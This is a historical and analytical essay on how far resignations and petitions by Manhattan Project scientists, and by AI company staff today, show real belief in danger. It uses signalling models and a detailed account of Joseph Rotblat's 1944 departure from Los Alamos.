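# Quitting and Petitioning Against Dangerous Work: The Atomic Scientists and AI Company Staff

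## The bomb project and its scientists, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Some of its scientists objected to what they were building. One left the laboratory designing the bomb, several wrote a report against using it on Japan without first demonstrating it, and dozens signed a petition to the President. In recent years some employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, have resigned over the dangers they see in the work, and others have signed open letters while still in their jobs.

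People naturally infer that someone who gives up a post or risks a career over a danger believes in that danger. The strength of that inference depends on what the person gave up or risked, who could see the act, and what else might explain it. The danger itself may not be real, since people can be sincere and wrong. In the atomic scientists' case, much depends on why they joined, what the Army let them know, and when they knew it.

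### Fission and the fear of Germany

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and neutrons, and the neutrons can split more nuclei. In a large enough mass of the right material, this chain reaction grows so fast that the mass explodes with far more force than the same weight of any chemical explosive.

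The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the project, that American-born physicists were so unused to thinking of their science as a military matter that they hardly knew what to do with the news of fission. A small group of foreign-born physicists around the Hungarian Leo Szilard, including Enrico Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, acted first. In the spring of 1939 they tried to persuade their colleagues in America and abroad to stop publishing on fission. The leading French physicist refused, and papers kept appearing for another year.

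The group also approached the government. Szilard and Wigner consulted Albert Einstein in July 1939, and a letter to President Roosevelt followed on 2 August. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that a chain reaction was almost certain to be achieved soon and that a bomb was conceivable, though much less certain. He closed by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. By April 1940 Washington's uranium committee had a report that a large section of that institute was working on uranium.

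The most explicit statement of the motive came from Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out how a bomb could be small enough to build. A bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. They reckoned that if a plant could separate it from the rest, about a pound would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. (They greatly underestimated the amount needed, and the Hiroshima bomb's force was about fifteen times their figure.) Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, thought that such a weapon would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it, but they still urged starting work at once. They argued that no shelter would protect a population against a German bomb, that the best reply was to threaten to use one in return, and that it would be too late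 to begin once Germany had its own. They acknowledged that they had no evidence that Germany was working on a bomb.

On this argument, the bomb was a deterrent, and the project was urgent because Germany might build one first. Many of the scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Fission had been discovered in Germany, Werner Heisenberg was still working there, and it seemed prudent to assume that the best German scientists had the full support of German industry. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the project, said long afterwards that it "was built on fear", in an interview quoted in the museum's *Robert Furman and the Alsos Mission*. He added that refugees who had studied under the Germans felt the threat most directly. Documents from 1939 and 1940 record the same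 fear, before there was any bombing to justify, so the evidence for it doesn't rest only on Furman's recollection, which may have simplified the motive.

### The sites and the people

American work stayed small for two years. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, a fraction of what it was spending on radar. Optimistic reports from British and American scientists then persuaded it to expand the work, and by early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for a single year.

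The bomb could use either of two explosives, uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the uranium-235, and Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium. The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago did the research on reactors and plutonium. Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. This division of labour affected the later protests because the sites were busiest at different times. Chicago's main task, research for plants that others would run, came early. Los Alamos did the last stage of the work, which peaked in 1945, just when the question of using the bomb came up.

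General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the whole project in September 1942. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, headed the British mission, the scientists Britain sent to join the project. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos. Groves had appointed him against the advice of security officers, who distrusted Oppenheimer because of his past association with Communists. Arthur Compton, an American Nobel laureate, ran the Met Lab, where James Franck, a German-born physicist and also a Nobel laureate, was a senior scientist. Szilard worked there too. He had done as much as anyone to get the project started but had no authority over any part of it.

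### Who could know, and who could be told

Refugee physicists asked for secrecy before the Army did, but the Army's rules went much further than a promise not to publish. The central rule was compartmentalisation, which meant that each person received only the information their job required. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, reports that employees worked in small teams, each on its own part of the task, and could not inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. It also reports that officials at one Oak Ridge plant gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Scientists generally knew that they were working towards a bomb, but compartmentalisation limited what they could learn beyond their own part of the work.

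The rules on sharing information between Chicago and Los Alamos were especially strict. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on a list of what the two laboratories could tell each other and who could do so. The list excluded weapons and development schedules. The most sensitive questions could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. A Met Lab chemist who wanted to object before the bomb fell on a city therefore had no regular way of finding out when that would be. He could not freely go to Los Alamos to ask, because travel between sites required Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Scientists within Los Alamos had more freedom. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where the senior staff could discuss the whole problem.

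Many scientists hated these rules, mostly because they slowed the work. Szilard told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the project by eighteen months, a figure that nobody can check. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the security policy depressed him and that he could do more for the war at Westinghouse. His case shows that a scientist could leave the bomb laboratory without objecting to the bomb. Franck, who also complained of wasted talent and time, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had been right to be unrelenting.

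The public knew even less about the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium, and the project's own censors read some 370 newspapers to check for compliance. Los Alamos had regular mail censorship from late 1943. During 1944 the War Department briefed seven leading members of Congress, who kept the project secret from nearly all their colleagues. Harry Truman learned the full scope of the project only on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became President.

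Groves had his own counterintelligence force to protect the project's secrets. Its agents worked under cover in offices and laboratories, and its surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers and carried concealed recording devices. Compton, Oppenheimer and Fermi had bodyguards from the same corps. During the war the force handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, most of them apparently careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). An employee who talked carelessly usually got a reprimand, a warning that the Espionage Act might apply, and an order not to do it again.

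The Espionage Act of 1917 was the main criminal threat. It carried prison for giving defence secrets to people not entitled to them, and allowed the death penalty for passing them to a foreign government in wartime. Congress made no law specifically for atomic secrets until 1946. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes that law as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The Army could also act more quickly, without a trial. When agents identified suspected Soviet informants at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and posted them somewhere harmless under observation. Those men were suspected spies, and dissenters did not routinely face the same treatment, but every scientist of military age could see that the organisation he worked for had this power. The project's official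 history nonetheless attributes most of the secrecy to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, and a protester had to reckon with those feelings in his colleagues and in himself.

A scientist with doubts could lawfully take them to his superiors, and through them to Washington, but not to a newspaper, his congressman or, in most cases, a friend at another site. If he resigned, only a few colleagues, a few administrators and the security officers would know why, and none of them could publish the reason.

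### From Strasbourg to Nagasaki

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1944 | American investigators at Strasbourg find papers showing that Germany has no atomic bomb |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes President |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 9 May 1945 | The Interim Committee meets for the first time |
| 31 May and 1 June 1945 | The committee discusses the use of the bomb with its Scientific Panel, then meets industrialists |
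| 21 June 1945 | The committee confirms its advice to use the bomb without warning |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 August 1945 | Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | Nagasaki |

The investigators at Strasbourg belonged to the Alsos mission, which Groves's organisation had set up in late 1943 to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. Its chief scientist, the Dutch-American physicist Samuel Goudsmit, knew the languages and the leading European physicists. He had never worked on the American bomb, so he had no secrets to give away if the Germans caught him. The mission's first trip, to southern Italy, produced little more than rumour. Houghton's doctoral thesis on American atomic intelligence records one second-hand report that the Germans had tried and failed to make a nuclear explosive, but the mission's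 own scientist did not rate the source highly.

The Germans had installed several of their nuclear scientists at the university in Strasbourg, and when American troops took the city, Goudsmit read their papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. The papers showed that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction, which put them roughly where the Americans had been in 1940. Goudsmit, whose account HistoryNet quotes, was struck by the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise". The physicist Nevill Mott (1948), in *Alsos*, a review of Goudsmit's book, took Strasbourg to be the point at which the mission first had certain proof.

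Groves took longer to rule out a German bomb, because about 1,200 tons of uranium ore that the German army had seized in Belgium in 1940 were still missing. After his men found most of it in a German salt mine in the spring of 1945, he wrote to the Army's Chief of Staff that a German bomb in this war was now definitely impossible. The Strasbourg papers did not settle the matter for everyone on the project either. They were secret intelligence, and physicists who needed to know only their own part of the bomb were not entitled to see them. Joseph Rotblat, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left. Others may well have had no certain news until Germany surrendered.

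The German failure changed little for the Army. In a report for Truman's briefing in April 1945, Groves, the head of the project, wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the report among other declassified documents. Germany was almost beaten when Groves wrote this, and "always" may overstate the case for the early years. Still, it shows that by then he had a different enemy in mind than many of the people working for him.

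Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, formed the Interim Committee in early May 1945, with Truman's approval, to advise on how to use the bomb in the war and what to do about atomic energy afterwards. Its members were nearly all civilians: senior officials, the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton (Arthur Compton's brother), and James Byrnes, who represented the President and would soon be Secretary of State. At its meeting of 31 May, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. It also dealt with the problem of "undesirable scientists" at that meeting.

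The committee had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the panel was meant to connect the laboratories with the policymakers. Three of its four members ran laboratories on the project, so a scientist who opposed using the bomb had to make his case through the men responsible for building it. Compton told the Met Lab staff about the committee's thinking on 2 June, and within days they had set up their own committee under Franck. The panel considered the dissenters' case and reported on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

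By then Germany had been out of the war for more than five weeks. Most of the scientists said they had joined the project to have a bomb before Hitler did. That reason no longer applied by the time there was a bomb to test, but almost all of them stayed.

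## When an action is evidence of belief

Almost everyone stayed on the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat, but that doesn't show they thought the work was harmless. Nor does Edward Condon's departure from Los Alamos show that he thought it was dangerous. To infer people's beliefs from their actions, one has to ask how someone with the opposite belief would have acted in the same position. Economists worked out much of this logic in the 1970s and 1980s, often using examples of job applicants, who want employers to think well of them whether or not they deserve it.

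### Costly signals and cheap talk

An employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until long after hiring them. Asking doesn't help, because every applicant can claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that the employer can learn something from an applicant's education only if getting it is less of a burden for productive workers than for unproductive ones, counting money, time and mental strain. If the burden is the same for everyone, everyone who faces the same wages will get the same amount of education, and the employer can't tell them apart.

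His numerical example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if he studied and 1 if he didn't, so he doesn't study. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 if she studies, so she does. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education makes nobody in the example more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. If the threshold is below 1 everyone studies, and if it is above 2 nobody does, so the employer learns nothing in either case.

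Education here is a costly signal, an action that reveals a trait or belief because it is more burdensome for people who lack it. The name is a little misleading, since a signal can work even when it burdens the honest person very little. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) gives the example of a gang tattoo. A member who stays loyal suffers nothing for having one, but a member who tries to join another group may die for it. Only the firmly loyal will get the tattoo, so it is good evidence of loyalty. People can also send a signal without intending to. Spence's applicants may simply want better wages, and a scientist may leave a laboratory because he can't bear to go on, but an observer can still infer a trait or belief from what they do.

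Economists call talk cheap when it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, so that lying carries no direct penalty. Listeners shouldn't always ignore it, though. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an applicant, Sally, and a company with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy. If an able Sally would find the easy job dull, and a less able Sally couldn't cope with the demanding one, she has no reason to lie and the company can just ask her whether she is able. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will say she is able either way, and the company learns nothing from her answer.

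Most conversations fall between these extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender and a receiver whose interests only partly coincide. In their model the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and under certain assumptions the message is more informative when the two sides' interests are more similar. Farrell and Rabin explain why vagueness helps. If Sally could name any level of ability and the company discounted her claim by a fixed amount, she would inflate her claim by the same amount. If the company recognises only a few broad levels, claiming the next one up may exaggerate her ability more than she wants.

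Real people also seem to lie less than these models predict. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to facts that people can withhold but can't falsify. A public warning from a scientist who hates lying falls somewhere in between. Readers can still ask "Why would she want me to think that?", the question Farrell and Rabin recommend to any listener.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

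The usual terms for dissent come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied people can leave an organisation, which he called exit, or object in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes leaving painful, so loyal people tend to stay and argue.

Hirschman treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty got in the way, and voice as more demanding, because complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. He later wrote that this reasoning was good for normal times, but that the protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 had reminded him of its limits. Some people find protest worthwhile in itself, so signing a petition may be no sacrifice for them.

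His original ranking suits a shopper changing brands better than a wartime physicist, who gave up his colleagues and his part in the war if he left, but might lose only his superiors' goodwill if he complained. In such workplaces, leaving will often be the greater sacrifice, but it is also harder for observers to interpret, because people who sign a petition endorse particular sentences, while those who resign may leave no statement at all.

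According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, leaving a group ends a person's complicity in what it does, and may also signal dissatisfaction and so push the group to change. Someone who cares only about complicity can leave silently. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 after well-known disagreements with President Trump. He then refrained from criticising Trump in public until June 2020, according to Public Books' *Listen Closely*.

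### A model of leaving

Spence's condition carries over to resignations with a few changes. An employee who leaves gives up *w*, which covers future pay, unearned shares and any other benefits of the job, but gains *b*, such as public attention or a new job. An employee who stays despite believing that the work is dangerous suffers *k*, the sum they would pay to escape the distress of contributing to it, while one who doesn't believe this suffers no such distress. All three quantities are measured in millions of dollars.

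A believer therefore gets *w* − *k* by staying and *b* by leaving, and leaves if *b* is greater than *w* − *k*. A non-believer gets *w* by staying and *b* by leaving, and leaves only if *b* is greater than *w*. The two act differently when

*w* − *k* < *b* < *w*.

If *w* is 2, *k* is 1.8 and *b* is 0.5, a believer gets *w* − *k* = 0.2 from staying and 0.5 from leaving, so he leaves. A non-believer gets 2 from staying and 0.5 from leaving, so he stays. Anyone who knows these numbers can therefore be certain that a person who leaves is a believer.

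Now suppose that 1.6 of the original 2 was in company shares and that the shares have since vested, which means that the employee has earned them and normally keeps them after leaving. Only 0.4 is still at stake. The believer leaves as before, but the non-believer now does better to leave too, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. Neither has changed their mind about anything, and a departure no longer distinguishes them. (For this reason the details of equity and exit contracts at AI companies affect what a resignation proves.)

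| Case | *w* | *k* | *b* | Believer | Non-believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the equity still unearned | 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | leaves | stays |
| Most of the equity vested | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | leaves | leaves |
| Large loss, larger gain | 5 | 1.8 | 6 | leaves | leaves |
| Milder distress | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | stays | stays |

A large sacrifice alone is not enough to show belief. In the third case, newspapers could truthfully report that the employee walked away from $5 million, but anyone with an offer worth $6 million would have done the same.

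A departure can also be good evidence without being a sacrifice. In the first case, the believer is 0.3 better off for leaving, once relief from distress counts as a benefit. The departure is still informative because a non-believer would lose 1.5 by imitating it. Biologists have reached a similar conclusion about animal signals, which many once thought had to be wasteful to be honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that an honest signal can have any cost, including a negative one. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating. Both papers concern evolution, which doesn't require the signaller to believe anything, but the same arithmetic applies to departures.

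The model's weakest assumption is that all believers suffer the same *k*. Some people who think their work is dangerous also think they make it safer by being there, and staying may cause them little distress or even give them some satisfaction. They behave like the believer in the last row of the table, who stays. So staying is much weaker evidence of disbelief than leaving is of belief.

### How much to change one's mind

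Because real employees differ, an observer has to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person holds the belief once their action is known. These are the odds before the action was known, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is if the person holds the belief than if they don't.

In a hypothetical company of 2,000 employees, 600 (30 per cent) believe that its work is seriously dangerous. Over some period, 5 per cent of the believers give up a good deal of money to leave and cite the danger, and 0.5 per cent of the others do the same for other reasons. That makes 30 believers and 7 non-believers. If an observer knows only that someone left in this way, the probability that they are a believer is 30 out of 37, or about 81 per cent.

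| Action | Probability for a believer | Probability for a non-believer | Likelihood ratio | Belief goes from 30% to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 81% |
| Stays | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 29% |
| Signs a letter the employer supports | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Doesn't sign that letter | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 20% |

Staying barely changes the estimate, because nearly everyone stays whatever they believe. Of the 1,963 people who remain, 570 are believers. The fact that hardly anyone resigned from a project is therefore very weak evidence of what its staff believed.

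Signing a letter that the employer supports is weak evidence of belief, because it pleases the boss and many people will sign without much conviction. Refusing to sign it is more informative than staying in the job. Where signing is easy and popular, a refusal is also more informative than a signature, though people may refuse because they dislike the wording or open letters in general.

The 81 per cent estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of non-believers would leave and give the same explanation, which is the figure outsiders are least able to judge. If a rival were hiring that season and the figure were 2.5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the departure would be no better evidence than the letter. The estimate also depends on the share of staff who were believers to begin with. If that share were only 5 per cent, a likelihood ratio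 of 10 would raise the probability that the person who left was a believer to only about 34 per cent.

Spence similarly described hiring as revising probabilities when new data arrive. But his employer eventually sees how well the new workers perform and corrects any mistaken assumptions about education. Nobody can check what a former employee believed, so the likelihood ratio for a resignation is a judgement that an observer can at best base on the relevant facts.

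### Four tests

Four questions bring out those facts, and they apply equally to a resignation in 1944 and a signature today.

1. What did it cost? Only losses that the person could have avoided by staying or keeping quiet count, less whatever they gained. The comparison that matters is with the cost to someone who didn't hold the belief.
2. Who could see it? People who can punish an act raise its cost, and people who can reward it lower the cost. An act that only a hostile superior sees is better evidence than the same act in front of an admiring public.
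3. What rival motives explain it? Spence noted that people may want education for enjoyment or status, and that an analyst has to add these returns to the wage. A resignation likewise may bring a better job, a quieter life or escape from a bad manager.
4. Which exact proposition does it support? "This technology could kill millions", "this company is careless" and "I should have no part in this" are different claims, and people can act on one without accepting the others.

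Observers most often skip the fourth question. Spence pointed out that a qualification can signal ability for some jobs and not for others, because it may be easier to earn for people with one kind of ability but not for people with another. Leaving has the same limitation. It separates people who would find it very painful to stay from people who wouldn't, and a belief about danger is only one source of that pain. A pacifist who expected the atomic bomb to fail could still have refused to work on it. His refusal would have been evidence that he thought taking part was wrong. A physicist could have expected a ruinous arms race and stayed anyway, because he thought that others would finish the bomb without him. Anyone who went by their actions alone would wrongly conclude that the pacifist saw more danger than the physicist did.

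Even when an act is excellent evidence that someone believes there is a danger, the belief may be false. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists were driven by a sincere fear that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb, but it was not.

When people judge that someone sincerely holds a belief, they easily go on to conclude that the belief is true. Brusse and colleagues examine a theory that relies largely on this tendency to explain why costly religious practices spread. According to the theory, churchgoers who watch others give money away conclude that the givers really believe, and then find the belief easier to adopt. The same effect appears outside religion. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* cites research in which people were more likely to install solar panels when those who recommended the panels had installed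 their own.

Copying the owner of the solar panels is quite reasonable, because she has probably looked into them and might well have found out if they were useless. A person's sincere belief is evidence about the world only to the extent that it depends on the facts. If 30 per cent of a company's staff would think its work dangerous whether or not it was, proof that one of them is sincere shouldn't change anybody's estimate of the danger. So the weight a dissenter's belief deserves also depends on what they were in a position to know. A chemist at the Met Lab knew a great deal about plutonium, but his job gave him no information about whether Japan was close to surrender.

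### Hard cases

Suppose first that nobody hears about the exit, so it brings no public attention and *b* is zero. The believer in the model with *w* at 2 and *k* at 1.8 would now stay, since staying is worth 0.2 and leaving is worth nothing. Only someone whose distress was worth more than 2 would leave. An unseen departure therefore implies a stronger conviction than a publicised one, unless private reasons such as illness or boredom explain it. But it can only be evidence if somebody eventually learns about it.

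*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) separates these two problems by distinguishing the production of a signal from its display. Running a marathon produces evidence of stamina, and showing someone the video displays it. In the paper's experiment, 215 Oxford students each divided £8 with another person, keeping either £7 or £4.50. They then played a second game in which they decided whether to trust one another with money. Some knew from the start that the second game was coming and that they could reveal how they had divided the £8. Others found out only afterwards.

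A generous split won the most trust when the giver hadn't known that it would matter later and the experimenters vouched for it. When students could say what they liked about their earlier choice, those who had been stingy lied about it and went on to betray the trust they won. The experiment put a few pounds at stake, not a career, and it measured trustworthiness rather than belief, but it suggests how to treat a departure that becomes known years later. Joseph Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, so he can hardly have left to win their approval. But anyone who explains such a departure decades later has an audience and a motive to tell the story well. A letter or security file from the time is closer to the experimenters' guarantee than a memoir is, because a memoir is more like the students' unsupported statements.

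An anonymous signature also removes the audience, but it removes the risk too, because the employer doesn't know whom to punish. Someone who only mildly agrees with the letter can sign, so a signature is almost no evidence of how strongly the signer agrees. It is still some evidence that they agree, because people have little reason to anonymously sign something they think is false, unless they have a grudge against the company. That evidence is much weaker if the organisers didn't check that the signers worked there. Anonymity is also a matter of degree, and a signer whose friends at work all know about it may gain their respect. Brusse and colleagues observe that a signalling explanation may fit even anonymous donations.

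Inside the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the few people who could see a protest had power over the protesters and little reason to reward them.

Someone who resigns to found a rival company may give up a fortune and still provide little evidence that they believe the work is dangerous. If the new venture is worth more to them than the old post, they would leave with or without that belief, and they could say they left over the danger in either case. In the model, leaving relieves a believer of *k*, but a founder who goes on doing the same kind of work still bears much of *k*. Their departure is therefore poor evidence that they think nobody should do the work. It fits much better with a belief that the work will go ahead anyway and that they would do it more carefully, which a sincere person can hold but an ambitious person would also find convenient. Their later conduct may help to distinguish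 the two, if the rival company accepts restraints that a founder who didn't believe in the danger would reject.

### Mixed motives

To decide whether an action is evidence of a belief, an observer only needs to judge whether the person would probably have done the same thing without it. This doesn't require finding a single motive. Someone who resigns usually has several, which may include vanity, exhaustion or ambition as well as fear of catastrophe, and may not know how much each contributed.

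The original numbers, with *w* at 2, *k* at 1.8 and *b* at 0.5, describe a case of mixed motives. Neither the believer's distress nor the attention she expects is enough on its own to make her leave, but the two together are. A cynic who said she had hoped for the attention would be right, but her departure would still be conclusive evidence of her belief, because a non-believer with the same hopes would have stayed.

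The objection is stronger when one motive produces another. An employee whom the company has passed over for promotion may come to sincerely see its work as reckless. Anyone who has already given up a lot to leave has a reason to keep believing that leaving was necessary. We can't detect this kind of self-deception from how much people gave up, since they really hold the belief and act on it. It matters more for accuracy than for sincerity, because a belief that grew out of resentment might have arisen whether or not there was any danger. What people said before they had a grievance, or before they had given anything up, is better evidence of whether their belief is accurate than how much they later gave up.

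## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos in December 1944, seven months before the first test of the bomb. He didn't explain why in print until 1985, after campaigning against nuclear weapons for nearly forty years. His essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Leaving the Bomb Project", is still the main source, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces a long extract as *Rotblat Account*. In 1989 he discussed the same events with the historian Martin Sherwin, and the museum publishes their conversation as *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

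Rotblat told Sherwin that for a long time he hadn't wanted to discuss the matter. He wrote the essay after John Holdren, one of the *Bulletin*'s editors, said he would do Rotblat a favour only if he wrote it. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that Rotblat wanted credit, though it too rests on his word.

### Why he joined

Rotblat trained in Warsaw under the physicist Ludwik Wertenstein. Early in 1939 he found that fission releases neutrons, and he calculated that a chain reaction could give off its energy in less than a microsecond, which would make it a bomb. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists had no business working on weapons of mass destruction. But he kept worrying that German physicists would have fewer scruples.

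That April he went to Liverpool for a year to work with James Chadwick on a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. He returned to Warsaw in August to fetch his wife, Tola, and to ask Wertenstein's advice. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. His only answer to the moral question was that he himself would never do such work, according to the essay passage in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought she wasn't fit to travel, so Rotblat went back to England without her. War broke out two days after he reached Liverpool, and Germany overran Poland within weeks.

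After that he took a plan for bomb research to Chadwick. He later described his aim as limited from the start. He thought Britain needed a bomb "in order that it should not be used", because only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the same argument in writing a few months later, so people in his position were at least making it at the time. Rotblat knew nothing of their work. In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that the restrictions on aliens kept him isolated and that he had only two assistants at first. He told Sherwin that he felt more responsible than colleagues whom others had recruited, because he had started the Liverpool work on his own initiative.

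In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to pool their efforts, on terms that limited the British mission to British subjects. Frisch, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs became citizens almost immediately. Rotblat refused citizenship because the Germans had murdered many of his former colleagues and he thought it his duty to return to Poland after the war and rebuild science teaching, according to the museum's profile of him, *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. The others sailed without him, but within two weeks Chadwick sent word that General Groves would make an exception. Rotblat took everything he owned to America because he meant to travel on from there to Poland.

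### From Groves's remark to Christmas Eve

At Los Alamos Rotblat first lodged with the Chadwicks, and Groves often came to dinner when he visited. Rotblat wrote in the essay that one evening in March 1944 Groves remarked that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat vouched for the meaning but not the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that the project was betraying an ally. He told Sherwin that he was too shocked to reply and that the conversation moved on. He thought he might have mentioned the remark to one colleague, Martin Deutsch.

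The Danish physicist Niels Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on his radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he foresaw between East and West. These talks added to Rotblat's worries, as he had not thought about the postwar world in those terms before. The size of the American effort also convinced him that Germany was unlikely to match it while fighting for survival, but he stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

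Chadwick had moved to Washington in the summer to run the mission. On a visit to Los Alamos that autumn, he told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat then asked to leave. Chadwick was unhappy about it and expected trouble with the Americans, but he took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the laboratory's head of security.

De Silva produced a thick file. His agents had been following Rotblat for months and had concluded that he was a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. A small part of the file was true. Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, Elspeth Bobbs, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished article in which he wrote that they talked about literature, politics and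 his personal affairs but never about the project. The agents had dated the conversations they reported, and Rotblat could show that many of the dates were impossible. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless. When the FBI traced Bobbs in 1950, she also denied the story.

Even so, De Silva insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to an article in The New York Review of Books by a writer who exchanged emails with him until a few days before his death in 2005. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he said goodbye to Oppenheimer without discussing the matter.

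Rotblat packed his research notes and letters in a box his assistant had made. Chadwick helped him put the box on the train from Washington to New York, but when Rotblat got there it had disappeared. Some people suspect de Silva took it. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

### How well the story holds up

Rotblat explained his decision many times after 1985. The table compares five of these accounts, including one that Susan Landau published in the *Bulletin* in 1996.

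| Account | What Groves said | What decided Rotblat | When he heard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 1985 | The bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets | Germany had abandoned its project | Towards the end of 1944 |
| Sherwin, 1989 | This was one of its purposes | Chadwick's news about Germany | October 1944 |
| Landau, 1996 | Not in the passage quoted | Chadwick's news about Germany | Late 1944, a few days before he asked to leave |
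| National Security Archive, 1998 | Not in his answer about why he left | Germany had abandoned its project | Towards the end of 1944 |
| Emails, by 2005 | The real reason was to keep the Russians in check | Chadwick's news about Germany | Late 1944 |

Rotblat's deciding reason is the same throughout. Digital Commonwealth's summary of his WGBH interview differs slightly, in that his reason for staying disappears once he sees that the bomb won't be ready before the war in Europe ends, but the essay includes that thought too. He told the story consistently for twenty years, which doesn't make it true, but he at least wasn't changing his main motive to suit his audience.

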